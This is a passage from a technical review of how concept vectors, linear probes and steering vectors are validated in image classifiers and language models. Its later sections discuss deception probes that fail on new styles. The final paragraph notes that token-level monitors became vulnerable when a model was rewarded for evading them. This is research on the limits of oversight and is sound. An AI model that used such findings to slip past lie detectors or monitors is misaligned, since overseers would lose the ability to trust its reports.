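But the rule describes the labels, not the network. As in the version of Elements where only triangles are red, a network can use an extra cue without losing accuracy. Even when all properties vary independently, a network could compute its score for "striped triangles" as 5 for a striped triangle plus 0.1 for anything red, and answer yes above 2.5. It would never make a mistake, and a TCAV score of 1 for "red" would be correct because red slightly raises the network's score. A researcher who trusted the class rule would count that TCAV score as an error of the method.

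Researchers can remove this doubt only by setting the model's weights themselves. Pahde and colleagues did this in a simulation where the concept direction was perpendicular to a linear model's gradient, but that model is far simpler than any network people want to audit. With natural photographs, researchers often settle for a reference they consider better than the vector under test, such as the species-balanced vector in *α-TCAV*'s bird experiment.

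### Shuffled labels and random weights

Some checks don't require knowing the right answer, because they destroy the connection that the method is meant to find. If the result stays the same, it didn't depend on that connection.

**Shuffling the concept labels** removes any relation between the photographs and the concept. A classifier trained on shuffled labels can still separate its training images perfectly if the layer has far more dimensions than there are images. *Probing the Probes* found perfect separation with the real labels for all 148 concepts it tested in a ResNet-50, so accuracy on the training images is no evidence that a classifier has learned the concept. On new images, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time.

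A small test set makes this comparison unreliable. Kim and colleagues held out one image for testing for every three they trained on. With 120 training images, that would mean 40 test images, and a classifier that guesses at random would have a 13% chance of getting at least 60% of them right.

Like a comparison with random vectors, shuffling the labels can't show whether a vector represents the concept it is named after. If all the striped photographs are close-ups, the true labels will beat the shuffled ones by a wide margin even if the vector mostly represents close-ups.

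**Randomizing the network's weights** tests whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. Yang and Kim cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency methods produced visually identical maps before and after randomization.

The result of a randomization test for TCAV depends on which weights the analyst randomizes. Randomizing only the layers after the chosen one changes the gradient of the class score but not the concept vector or its accuracy. The TCAV score, averaged over many randomized networks, should then be about 0.5, because reversing the final weights flips the sign of every sensitivity score. A single randomized network isn't enough, because its gradient still has a particular direction and can produce a score far from 0.5.

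Randomizing the earlier layers tests whether a classifier can detect a concept because the network learned it. The classifier's accuracy may stay fairly high, since random transformations can preserve much of the information in an image. If it does, the classifier's success comes more from the images than from the network's training.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the class only from concept readings. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random directions gave nearly the same class accuracy as an equal number of named concepts.

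A layer with two units is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose the random directions are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the readings are $r_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $r_2 = 3a_1 + a_2$. The final classifier can recover both activations:

$$a_1 = \frac{2r_2 - r_1}{5}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3r_1 - r_2}{5}$$

It can then make the same predictions as the original network, whatever names the analyst gives the two readings. Accurate class predictions are therefore not evidence that the concept vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

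### What high concept accuracy is evidence for

*Probing the Probes* tested the usual accuracy check by training vectors on images that don't show the concept. For each of the 148 concepts, all objects such as "horse" or "car", it first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. It then trained a second classifier to separate the first classifier's false positives from other images without the object.

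On balanced test sets, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time and the classifiers trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time. The classifiers trained on mistakes had no labelled examples of the object, but they still achieved 24 of the ordinary classifiers' 31 percentage points above chance. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

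Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the first classifier picked the images used to train the second. The mistakes may also include animals that look like horses, or horses that the annotators missed, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of the accuracy came from the background. But a vector learned entirely from wrong examples can pass an accuracy check.

A second test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The table also gives the share of a vector's positive evidence that came from inside the object's outline. "Segmentation" vectors are trained to match that outline, and "pooled" vectors have the same weights at every position.

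| Vector | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The logistic regression vectors lost most of their advantage over guessing on the edited images. Part of the drop may come from the images' odd appearance, which could make any object harder to recognize. But the segmentation vectors did worse than the logistic regression vectors on normal images and better on edited ones, as one would expect if the logistic regression vectors relied on the background.

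The difference of means did worst on the new backgrounds. *Probing the Probes* explains that if a background feature appears in 99 of 100 concept examples, one counterexample barely changes the average, while a classifier can shift its boundary to account for it. More training images made the classifiers more accurate but didn't help the difference of means. The result fits the earlier finding that a difference of means keeps every feature correlated with the concept.

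In the same network, TCAV scores showed a clear effect of "dog" on the dog breeds in most layers, but not in several late ones. Concepts usually become easier to read in later layers, so *Probing the Probes* attributes the missing effect to poorly aligned vectors and advises against choosing a layer by accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared accuracy directly with the direction of the vector. They used Elements, where they could calculate a reference direction for each concept, and trained the network on images with several objects. The task was then to classify images with a single object. They learned concept vectors from four kinds of image:

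| Concept examples | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on task images | Cosine with reference direction | Class accuracy with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 100% |
| Several objects, all showing the concept | 100% | 70% | 0.97 | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one showing it | 82% | 89% | 0.57 | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 0.47 | 21% |

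The last column uses the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so errors in the concept readings lower its scores. A classifier trained on the readings instead reached 100% in every row, which hid those errors.

The abstract patterns most closely match common practice, where analysts learn a vector for "striped" from a texture collection and apply it to photographs of animals. An analyst who tested the vector learned from abstract patterns only on more patterns would see 98% accuracy and have no reason to doubt it.

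Testing on the task images exposes that vector but ranks the two middle ones in the wrong order. The vector with 70% accuracy points almost exactly in the reference direction, while the one with 89% accuracy points far from it. This is probably because accuracy also depends on the classifier's offset. A classifier trained on images full of striped objects may have a threshold too high to detect a single one. TCAV doesn't use the offset, so the less accurate vector is the better choice for it.

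Schmalwasser and colleagues found an even wider gap when they used a different method to train vectors on task images with a quarter of the concept labels flipped at random. These vectors detected the concepts with 98% accuracy, but their average cosine with the reference direction was only 0.02. The researchers count this as a success because their definition of faithfulness is about reading the concept correctly, but it would be a failure for an analyst who wanted to move activations along the concept.

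They also suggest a check that needs no concept labels for the task. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish the images in the probe dataset from the images under study. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated difference between the two sources is

$$d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In Elements, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors that concept classifiers made when moved from one image source to another. That figure comes from comparisons among only four sources, so it may not hold as well for photographs. A large difference is a reason for doubt, but a small one doesn't rule out a feature that accompanies the concept in both sources.

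### Looking at what the vector responds to

Sorting images by their similarity to a vector can reveal that the vector is mislabeled, even when accuracy is high. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing ties. This result fits the label, but it is easy to see an expected concept in only three images.

*Probing the Probes* found top-ranked images less useful than other visualizations for detecting unwanted features. It ranked only images that contain the object, so every top image for "car" showed a car as well as a road and buildings. Ranking images without cars would separate these features, since empty roads at the top would show that the vector responds to roads.

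A localization map shows where the evidence lies within an image. For a layer with $C$ channels and $H \times W$ positions, *Probing the Probes* calculates the contribution of each position as

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{cij}\,a_{cij}$$

where $b$ is the classifier's offset. The contributions add up to the classifier's output for the image. For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph, possibly because the network detects there whether it shows the sky. Neither the sorted images nor the accuracy had made this easy to notice.

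The last column of the background table comes from the same maps. For logistic regression, only 16.1% of the positive evidence came from inside the object. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because some objects cover as little as 1% of the image, and evidence spread evenly over such an image would score only 1%. In a late layer, each position also receives information from a large part of the photograph, so evidence just outside the object's outline may still come from the object.

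### Removing or inserting the concept

Interventions test more directly whether the network uses a concept, because they change either the activations or the image and record what the network does. These two kinds of change test different things.

*Why Fake?* (2026) intervenes on the activations of networks that detect faked images. It splits a layer's activations into concept coefficients and a remainder, then combines one image's remainder with another image's coefficients. If the prediction follows the coefficients, they contain the information the classifier uses. But their labels could still be wrong. If a coefficient labelled "blurred edge" also encoded information about image compression, swapping it would transfer both.

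*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes the concepts that contributed most to a prediction and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of contributing concepts at random. The random comparison matters because removing anything from a network tends to lower its accuracy. The paper also keeps only the top concepts, to test whether they are enough for the prediction. Like the swap, these tests show whether a vector affects the prediction but not what the vector means.

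An analyst can instead edit the image, for example by removing a zebra's stripes, and then compare the change in the activations with the "striped" vector and the change in the class score with the TCAV result. The main difficulty, as Yang and Kim point out, is that a network may fail on edited images because they look unlike its training data, and retraining it on such images produces a different network. The training data probably included no zebras without stripes, for example. BAM partly avoids this problem because removing a pasted object restores an ordinary photograph.

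### Which check detects which failure

The table shows whether each of these checks can detect the failures described in earlier sections. "Partly" means the check can detect the failure only in some cases.

| Check | Wrong example set | Distractors | Entanglement | Layer disagreement | Run variance | False significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the same source | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
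| Accuracy on another source or with new backgrounds | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Shuffled concept labels | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Random weights after the layer | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Sorting images by the vector | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Localization maps | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| New concept and negative examples in each run | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
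| Scores from several layers | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Adding or removing the concept in images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Held-out accuracy, the most common check, detects almost none of these failures. Even accuracy measured on new sources can't reveal distractors, because a filter can detect stripes perfectly and still give the wrong sign. Localization maps can separate a sidewalk from the hedge beside it, but not "red" from "triangle" when both occupy the same pixels.

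Image edits detect the most, provided they change only the concept. But they can't always resolve conflicting results from different layers, because an edit changes the activations by much more than the tiny step used to compute a TCAV score. A TCAV score and an edit can therefore show opposite effects even when both are correct.

A vector can pass every check and still have the wrong label. Suppose nearly all the horses in the concept examples wear saddles. The vector for "horse" could respond mainly to saddles and still work on new backgrounds, because the saddle moves with the horse. Localization maps would highlight the horse's back, which looks reasonable, and deleting the horse would delete the saddle too. Testing the vector on horses without saddles could reveal the error, but only someone who already suspected saddles would think to do that.

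Success on networks with known answers provides limited reassurance. If a method gave the right answer in 20 out of 20 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies to a new model only if the model resembles the test cases, and few models under audit resemble a network trained on images with dogs pasted into them.

An analyst can make the test more relevant by training a copy of the audited model on images with an artificial cue, such as a coloured mark on most photographs of one class. Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, so failing to detect the mark would be a good reason not to trust the method on the original model. Detecting it would be weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a mark that looks the same in every photograph is much easier to capture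 in one vector than stripes that vary from animal to animal.

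## Whether the same failures affect language-model probes and steering vectors

Researchers who monitor or control language models also use directions learned from examples. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations while the model runs to change its output. Like a CAV, each is learned by contrasting one layer's activations on two sets of examples, usually with a classifier or a difference of means, so each could fail in the same ways.

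Researchers judge them differently, though. They score a probe by how well it detects the property in labelled text. They can test a steering vector by adding it and recording what the model does, whereas a TCAV score only infers the effect of a tiny step from a gradient. Suppose $m(x)$ measures how strongly the model prefers the intended answer to prompt $x$, and $m_\lambda(x)$ is the same quantity after adding $\lambda$ times the vector. The share of prompts with

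$$m_\lambda(x) - m(x) > 0$$

is then a TCAV score with a finite step in place of the gradient. If the share is 0.65, the other 35% of prompts don't move towards the intended answer.

A steering vector's effect on a model's answers isn't enough to establish what the vector represents. A vector labelled "honesty" might change the answers by making the model more cautious. The table summarizes the evidence for each failure, where "open" means that none of the experiments described below tests that failure directly.

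| Failure | Probes | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Results depend on the chosen examples | Shown | Shown for the direction, largely contradicted for the average effect |
| The direction includes a correlated feature | Shown | Suspected |
| Classifier weights miss the direction of change | Open; the weights help detection | Shown |
| Results depend on the random draw | Shown for TCAV scores on text | Largely contradicted above about 100 pairs |
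| Results depend on layer or position | Shown | Shown |
| An average hides opposite effects | Open | Shown |
| Someone has altered the examples | Open | Open |

### Effects on individual prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality or attitudes. For each question, they recorded the activations once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations. The two inputs for each question differ only in the answer, such as "A" or "B", so the format largely determines the choice of negative examples.

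They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the answer margin, which is the model's score for the intended answer minus its score for the other one. The steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these margins, so it is 2 if each extra unit of strength raises the margin by 2. A negative value means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

Steerability varied widely between behaviours and between prompts for the same behaviour. Every behaviour had some prompts with negative steerability, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the prompts. In some of the less steerable datasets, the prompts formed two clusters, one of which could have negative steerability.

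Part of this variation depended on which letter stood for the intended answer. The vector for one dataset about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, worked better when that letter was B, while the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random in the training pairs, so the difference between "A" and "B" should mostly cancel out of the average. They suspect that the vectors still encode spurious features. Alternatively, the vector may not encode the letter, but the model may respond to the vector differently depending on which letter stands for the intended answer. In that case, balancing the training examples would not remove the effect.

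A steering vector can have a statistically significant average effect and still have the opposite effect on many prompts. Suppose a vector raises the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between prompts. With 500 prompts, $t = 0.5/(2/\sqrt{500}) = 5.6$, which is highly significant. But if the effects are normally distributed, the vector lowers the margin on about 40% of the prompts.

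Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by inserting instructions for or against the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones too, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a problem when steering a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

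### Agreement among the training pairs

The two models found largely the same datasets easy or hard to steer, which suggests that the cause lies in the behaviour or its examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated the cause in 36 of these datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat. He trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

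Braun measured how well the training pairs agree by taking the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer prompts moving the wrong way. The rank correlations across datasets were statistically significant, as were those for a second measure, how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the vector. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same findings from this line of work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

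The pairs' differences align more closely with the vector than with each other. If all the differences have the same length and the average cosine between two of them is $c$, their average cosine with the vector is about $\sqrt{c}$ in a large sample. An average cosine of 0.3 with the vector therefore means that the average cosine between two differences is only about 0.09.

Steering can fail when the differences between training pairs point in different directions. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (3, 1) and the other half by (−1, 1), so the steering vector, their mean, is (1, 1). On prompts of the first kind, the answer margin has the gradient (1, 0.5), and the vector raises the margin by 1.5. On prompts of the second kind, the gradient is (−1, 0.5), and the vector lowers the margin by 0.5, although steering with (−1, 1) would raise it by 1.5. The average effect is positive, but the margin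 falls on half of the prompts. More training pairs would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of (1, 1) more precise.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors for a behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. No format was clearly better than the others, and for many pairs of formats, the correlation of their effects across datasets was above 0.8. The nearly perpendicular "chair" vectors left open whether very different vectors for a concept lead to different results. Braun's vectors led to similar conclusions about which behaviours are steerable, but their effects on individual prompts were much less correlated, and some of the correlations were negative.

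In some formats, Braun gave the positive prompts instructions or worked examples that encourage the behaviour, and gave the negative prompts ones that discourage it. The pairs then agreed more, presumably because the added texts contribute a similar difference to each pair, but steering didn't become more reliable. Agreement may therefore help to compare behaviours tested in one format, but an analyst can't improve a vector just by finding a format with higher agreement.

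### How much the draw of examples matters

Agreement also determines how many pairs a stable vector needs. Under the same assumptions, a vector computed from $n$ pairs has a cosine with its long-run average of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-c}{cn}}}$$

With $c = 0.09$, this is 0.71 for 10 pairs and 0.95 for 100. With $c = 0.01$, it is only 0.71 for 100 pairs. In Braun's experiments, the more steerable datasets did stabilise faster. For most datasets, the cosine with the vector from 500 pairs was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, but sampling noise seems too small to explain why a third of prompts move the wrong way.

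Pairing positive and negative examples can reduce the variance of their average difference. If positive and negative activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the average of $n$ differences has variance $0.2/n$. With two independent sets of $n$ examples, the variance would be $2/n$, so 100 pairs give the same variance as 1,000 unpaired examples of each kind.

TCAV on text uses unpaired random examples, and its scores remain noisier. In the BERT classifier of film reviews, the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted for logistic regression give these values at 300 random examples:

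| BERT layer | Variance of the vector | Standard deviation of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layer 2 | 0.134 | 0.09 |
| Encoder layer 4 | 0.110 | 0.15 |

The layer with the slightly noisier vector has the steadier score, so an analyst can't tell from the vector alone how stable a score is. For the language model SmolLM2, Wenkmann and Garreau plot their results without fitted values and say they further support the $1/N$ trend.

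### Detecting a property and changing the output

Classifier weights cancel unrelated variation, while a difference of means follows the change in activations. For language models, the choice between the two methods matters little when their directions nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions for two traits. For compassion, the average cosine between them was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of 37 degrees.

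The paper attributes the gap in Qwen to overlap between the honest and dishonest examples, which makes logistic regression rotate its boundary to classify more of them correctly. It suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That would be right for a detector, but for steering, the rotation could just as well move the vector away from the change it is supposed to produce.

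*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests whether the same directions work best for both tasks, using a family of directions that runs from good probes to the difference of means. As the directions approached the difference of means, detection got worse, falling to an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, while steering tended to get stronger. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answer margin only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same level of side effects. The size of the gap depended on the concept. Sentiment appeared to be an exception, which the paper attributes mostly to its use of different texts for probing and steering.

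The same paper tested directions transferred from one model to another. In all twelve combinations of models and concepts, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing. A transferred difference of means had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vector. So a direction's success at detecting a property in a second model is weak evidence that it will also steer that model. The paper treats this as a tendency because it tested only three models.

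Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that probes steer poorly partly because much of what they use to detect a concept lies in directions that have little effect on the rest of the model. They compared probe vectors with difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts in four language models. A step of the same length changed the model's output 26.4% more along the difference of means than along the probe vector.

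Their remedy is a causal probe. They find the 128 directions in a layer to which the output is most sensitive and keep the probe's weights within them during training. To score steering, they combined how clearly the concept appeared in the generated text with how fluent the text was:

| Model | Improvement over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
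| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Causal probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, so they are mainly useful to someone who wants a single direction for both detection and steering.

### Structure or memorised labels

A probe can also detect a property accurately even if the model doesn't represent it in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from structure in the activations or from memorising labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. A probe with enough capacity can learn these labels word by word and do well on new sentences that contain the same words.

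A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe reaches 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, while another reaches 94% and 70%. The second probe is less accurate but is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Memorising these labels therefore helps a probe on the test set, and the analyst can measure how much. This makes a control task stricter than shuffling the labels of individual images, where memorising doesn't help on new images.

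One of Braun's results shows why a control is needed. He fitted linear classifiers to 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset, and the classifiers separated the two sets almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But he measured the separation on the same activations he used for fitting, and a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions under practically any labelling. The separation is therefore not evidence that the model represents those behaviours linearly. The gap between the two sets was, however, narrower for less steerable behaviours.

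Control tasks don't detect correlated features. If every false statement in a dataset has the same phrasing, a probe can learn the phrasing, fail on random labels and appear highly selective.

### Layers, words and contexts

When layers disagree, a TCAV analyst has no good way to choose between them, but someone steering a model can pick the layer where steering works best. Tan and colleagues tested every layer on separate validation questions and found that the best layer was much the same across many datasets. They then used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen throughout.

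Position is harder to settle, because a language model produces activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that most tokens in a passage that expresses a concept look no different from tokens elsewhere, while a few respond very strongly. They call those few SuperActivators. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting concepts in three text datasets with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

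| Dataset | Last token | Mean of all tokens | Whole-text embedding | SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Detection got worse when Goldberg and colleagues included tokens beyond the top 5 to 10% of those labelled with the concept. Averaging over a passage therefore dilutes the signal, and the last token may not contain it.

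They trace the pattern to attention, the operation by which each token collects information from others. In their simplified model, a token's concept activation $s_i$ changes from one layer to the next as

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each token. Suppose 98 tokens have an activation of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, with $\lambda = \gamma = 1$. After one step, the values are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the two strongest tokens has grown from 1 to 1.57, but the gap below them only to 1.13. The stronger a token is, the larger the share of its attention that goes to the two strong tokens, itself included: 39% for the strongest, 9% for the next and 2% for the rest. The strongest token therefore gains the most. After many steps, attention settles on the extreme tokens and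 the relative differences among the strong ones disappear.

For steering, Shafran and Geva show that the surrounding text matters as much as the vector. They measure a concept by the total probability of words associated with it and write the effect of a small step along $v$ as a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that turns a change in activations into a change in the scores of all possible next tokens, and $r$ is 1 for tokens associated with the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability $p$. The factors have these meanings:

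- **Capacity** is how much the step changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness** is how easily the concept's words can gain probability. If their total probability is $P$, this factor equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 for $P = 0.5$ but only 0.03 for $P = 0.001$.
- **Alignment** is whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

A test on 16,000 web texts compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the vector could suppress its own concept.

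Position and context can change these factors a lot. In one prompt, box A is blue and box B is green, and the model has to name the colour of A. The "green" vector had an alignment of 0.88 at the earlier word "green" and 0.14 at the end of the prompt, so adding it at the earlier position had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large. Shafran and Geva also computed the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept had an average pairwise cosine below 0.2.

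This could explain why the vectors that Tan and colleagues tested moved so many prompts the wrong way, since a fixed vector can't align with directions that vary so much between contexts. The link is indirect because Shafran and Geva studied other models and measured word probabilities in running text, not answers to multiple-choice questions. A low cosine between the best directions also overstates how differently they act, because many directions can promote the same words. Shafran and Geva got more informative evidence by using one context's best direction in another, where it kept at most 40% of the alignment that the second context's own direction had.

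### Truth and deception probes on new data

Probes for lies are a hard test of whether a direction represents its label, because developers want them to work on lies unlike those in the training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several datasets in Llama-3.3-70B. Their AUROC was above 0.95 on new examples from the same dataset. Probes for five kinds of truth also worked on one another's data. But probes failed on those five kinds when they were trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies.

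The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so the output was related to truth but had the wrong sign. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every dataset, so a direction that works across all of them exists, but training on a narrow dataset doesn't produce it.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the style of the text. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, deception probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed on altered text. At 27 billion parameters, a change of style alone reduced them to chance. Under standard training, larger models seemed to have worse probes. When Kumar added examples in varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on unseen styles rose to between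 0.979 and 0.983 at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. The failures were therefore due to the limited range of training examples, not the size of the model or the use of a linear probe.

Deception data can also confound two concepts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes from settings where the true answer is always the prescribed answer, so such data can't show whether a probe detects truth or compliance.

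A probe can fail even if the model still represents whether statements are true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work that describes a change of context as rotating and rescaling the truth direction. If the direction rotates by 120 degrees, the old probe has a cosine of −0.5 with the new direction and tends to give reversed answers, but a probe trained in the new context could still be accurate.

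Perfect transfer between topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12 facts from one of three subjects: geography, science or history. The probe's AUROC on the other two subjects was 1.000 every time. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned that template. A test with a different form of deception would be stricter.

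Most attempts to improve these probes therefore start with the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on role-play in which personas contradict the facts. All eight are linear, and according to the paper, they differ most in the make-up of their training data. One is trained on each statement in both affirmative and negated form, which stops the probe from using the word "not" as a clue to falsehood.

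*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) prompts a model to adopt harmful and harmless personas, finds the few directions in which the model's activations vary most across personas, and trains probes only on those directions. These probes generalised better across datasets than probes trained on the full activations. With fewer directions available, a probe has fewer ways to rely on style or phrasing, provided the personas themselves don't differ in style.

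Better data may not help if training rewards the model for evading the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites experiments in which monitors that read individual tokens became highly vulnerable once researchers rewarded a model for evading them. Image classifiers audited with TCAV aren't normally trained this way, but a developer could create the same incentive in a language model by using a probe's output as a training signal.
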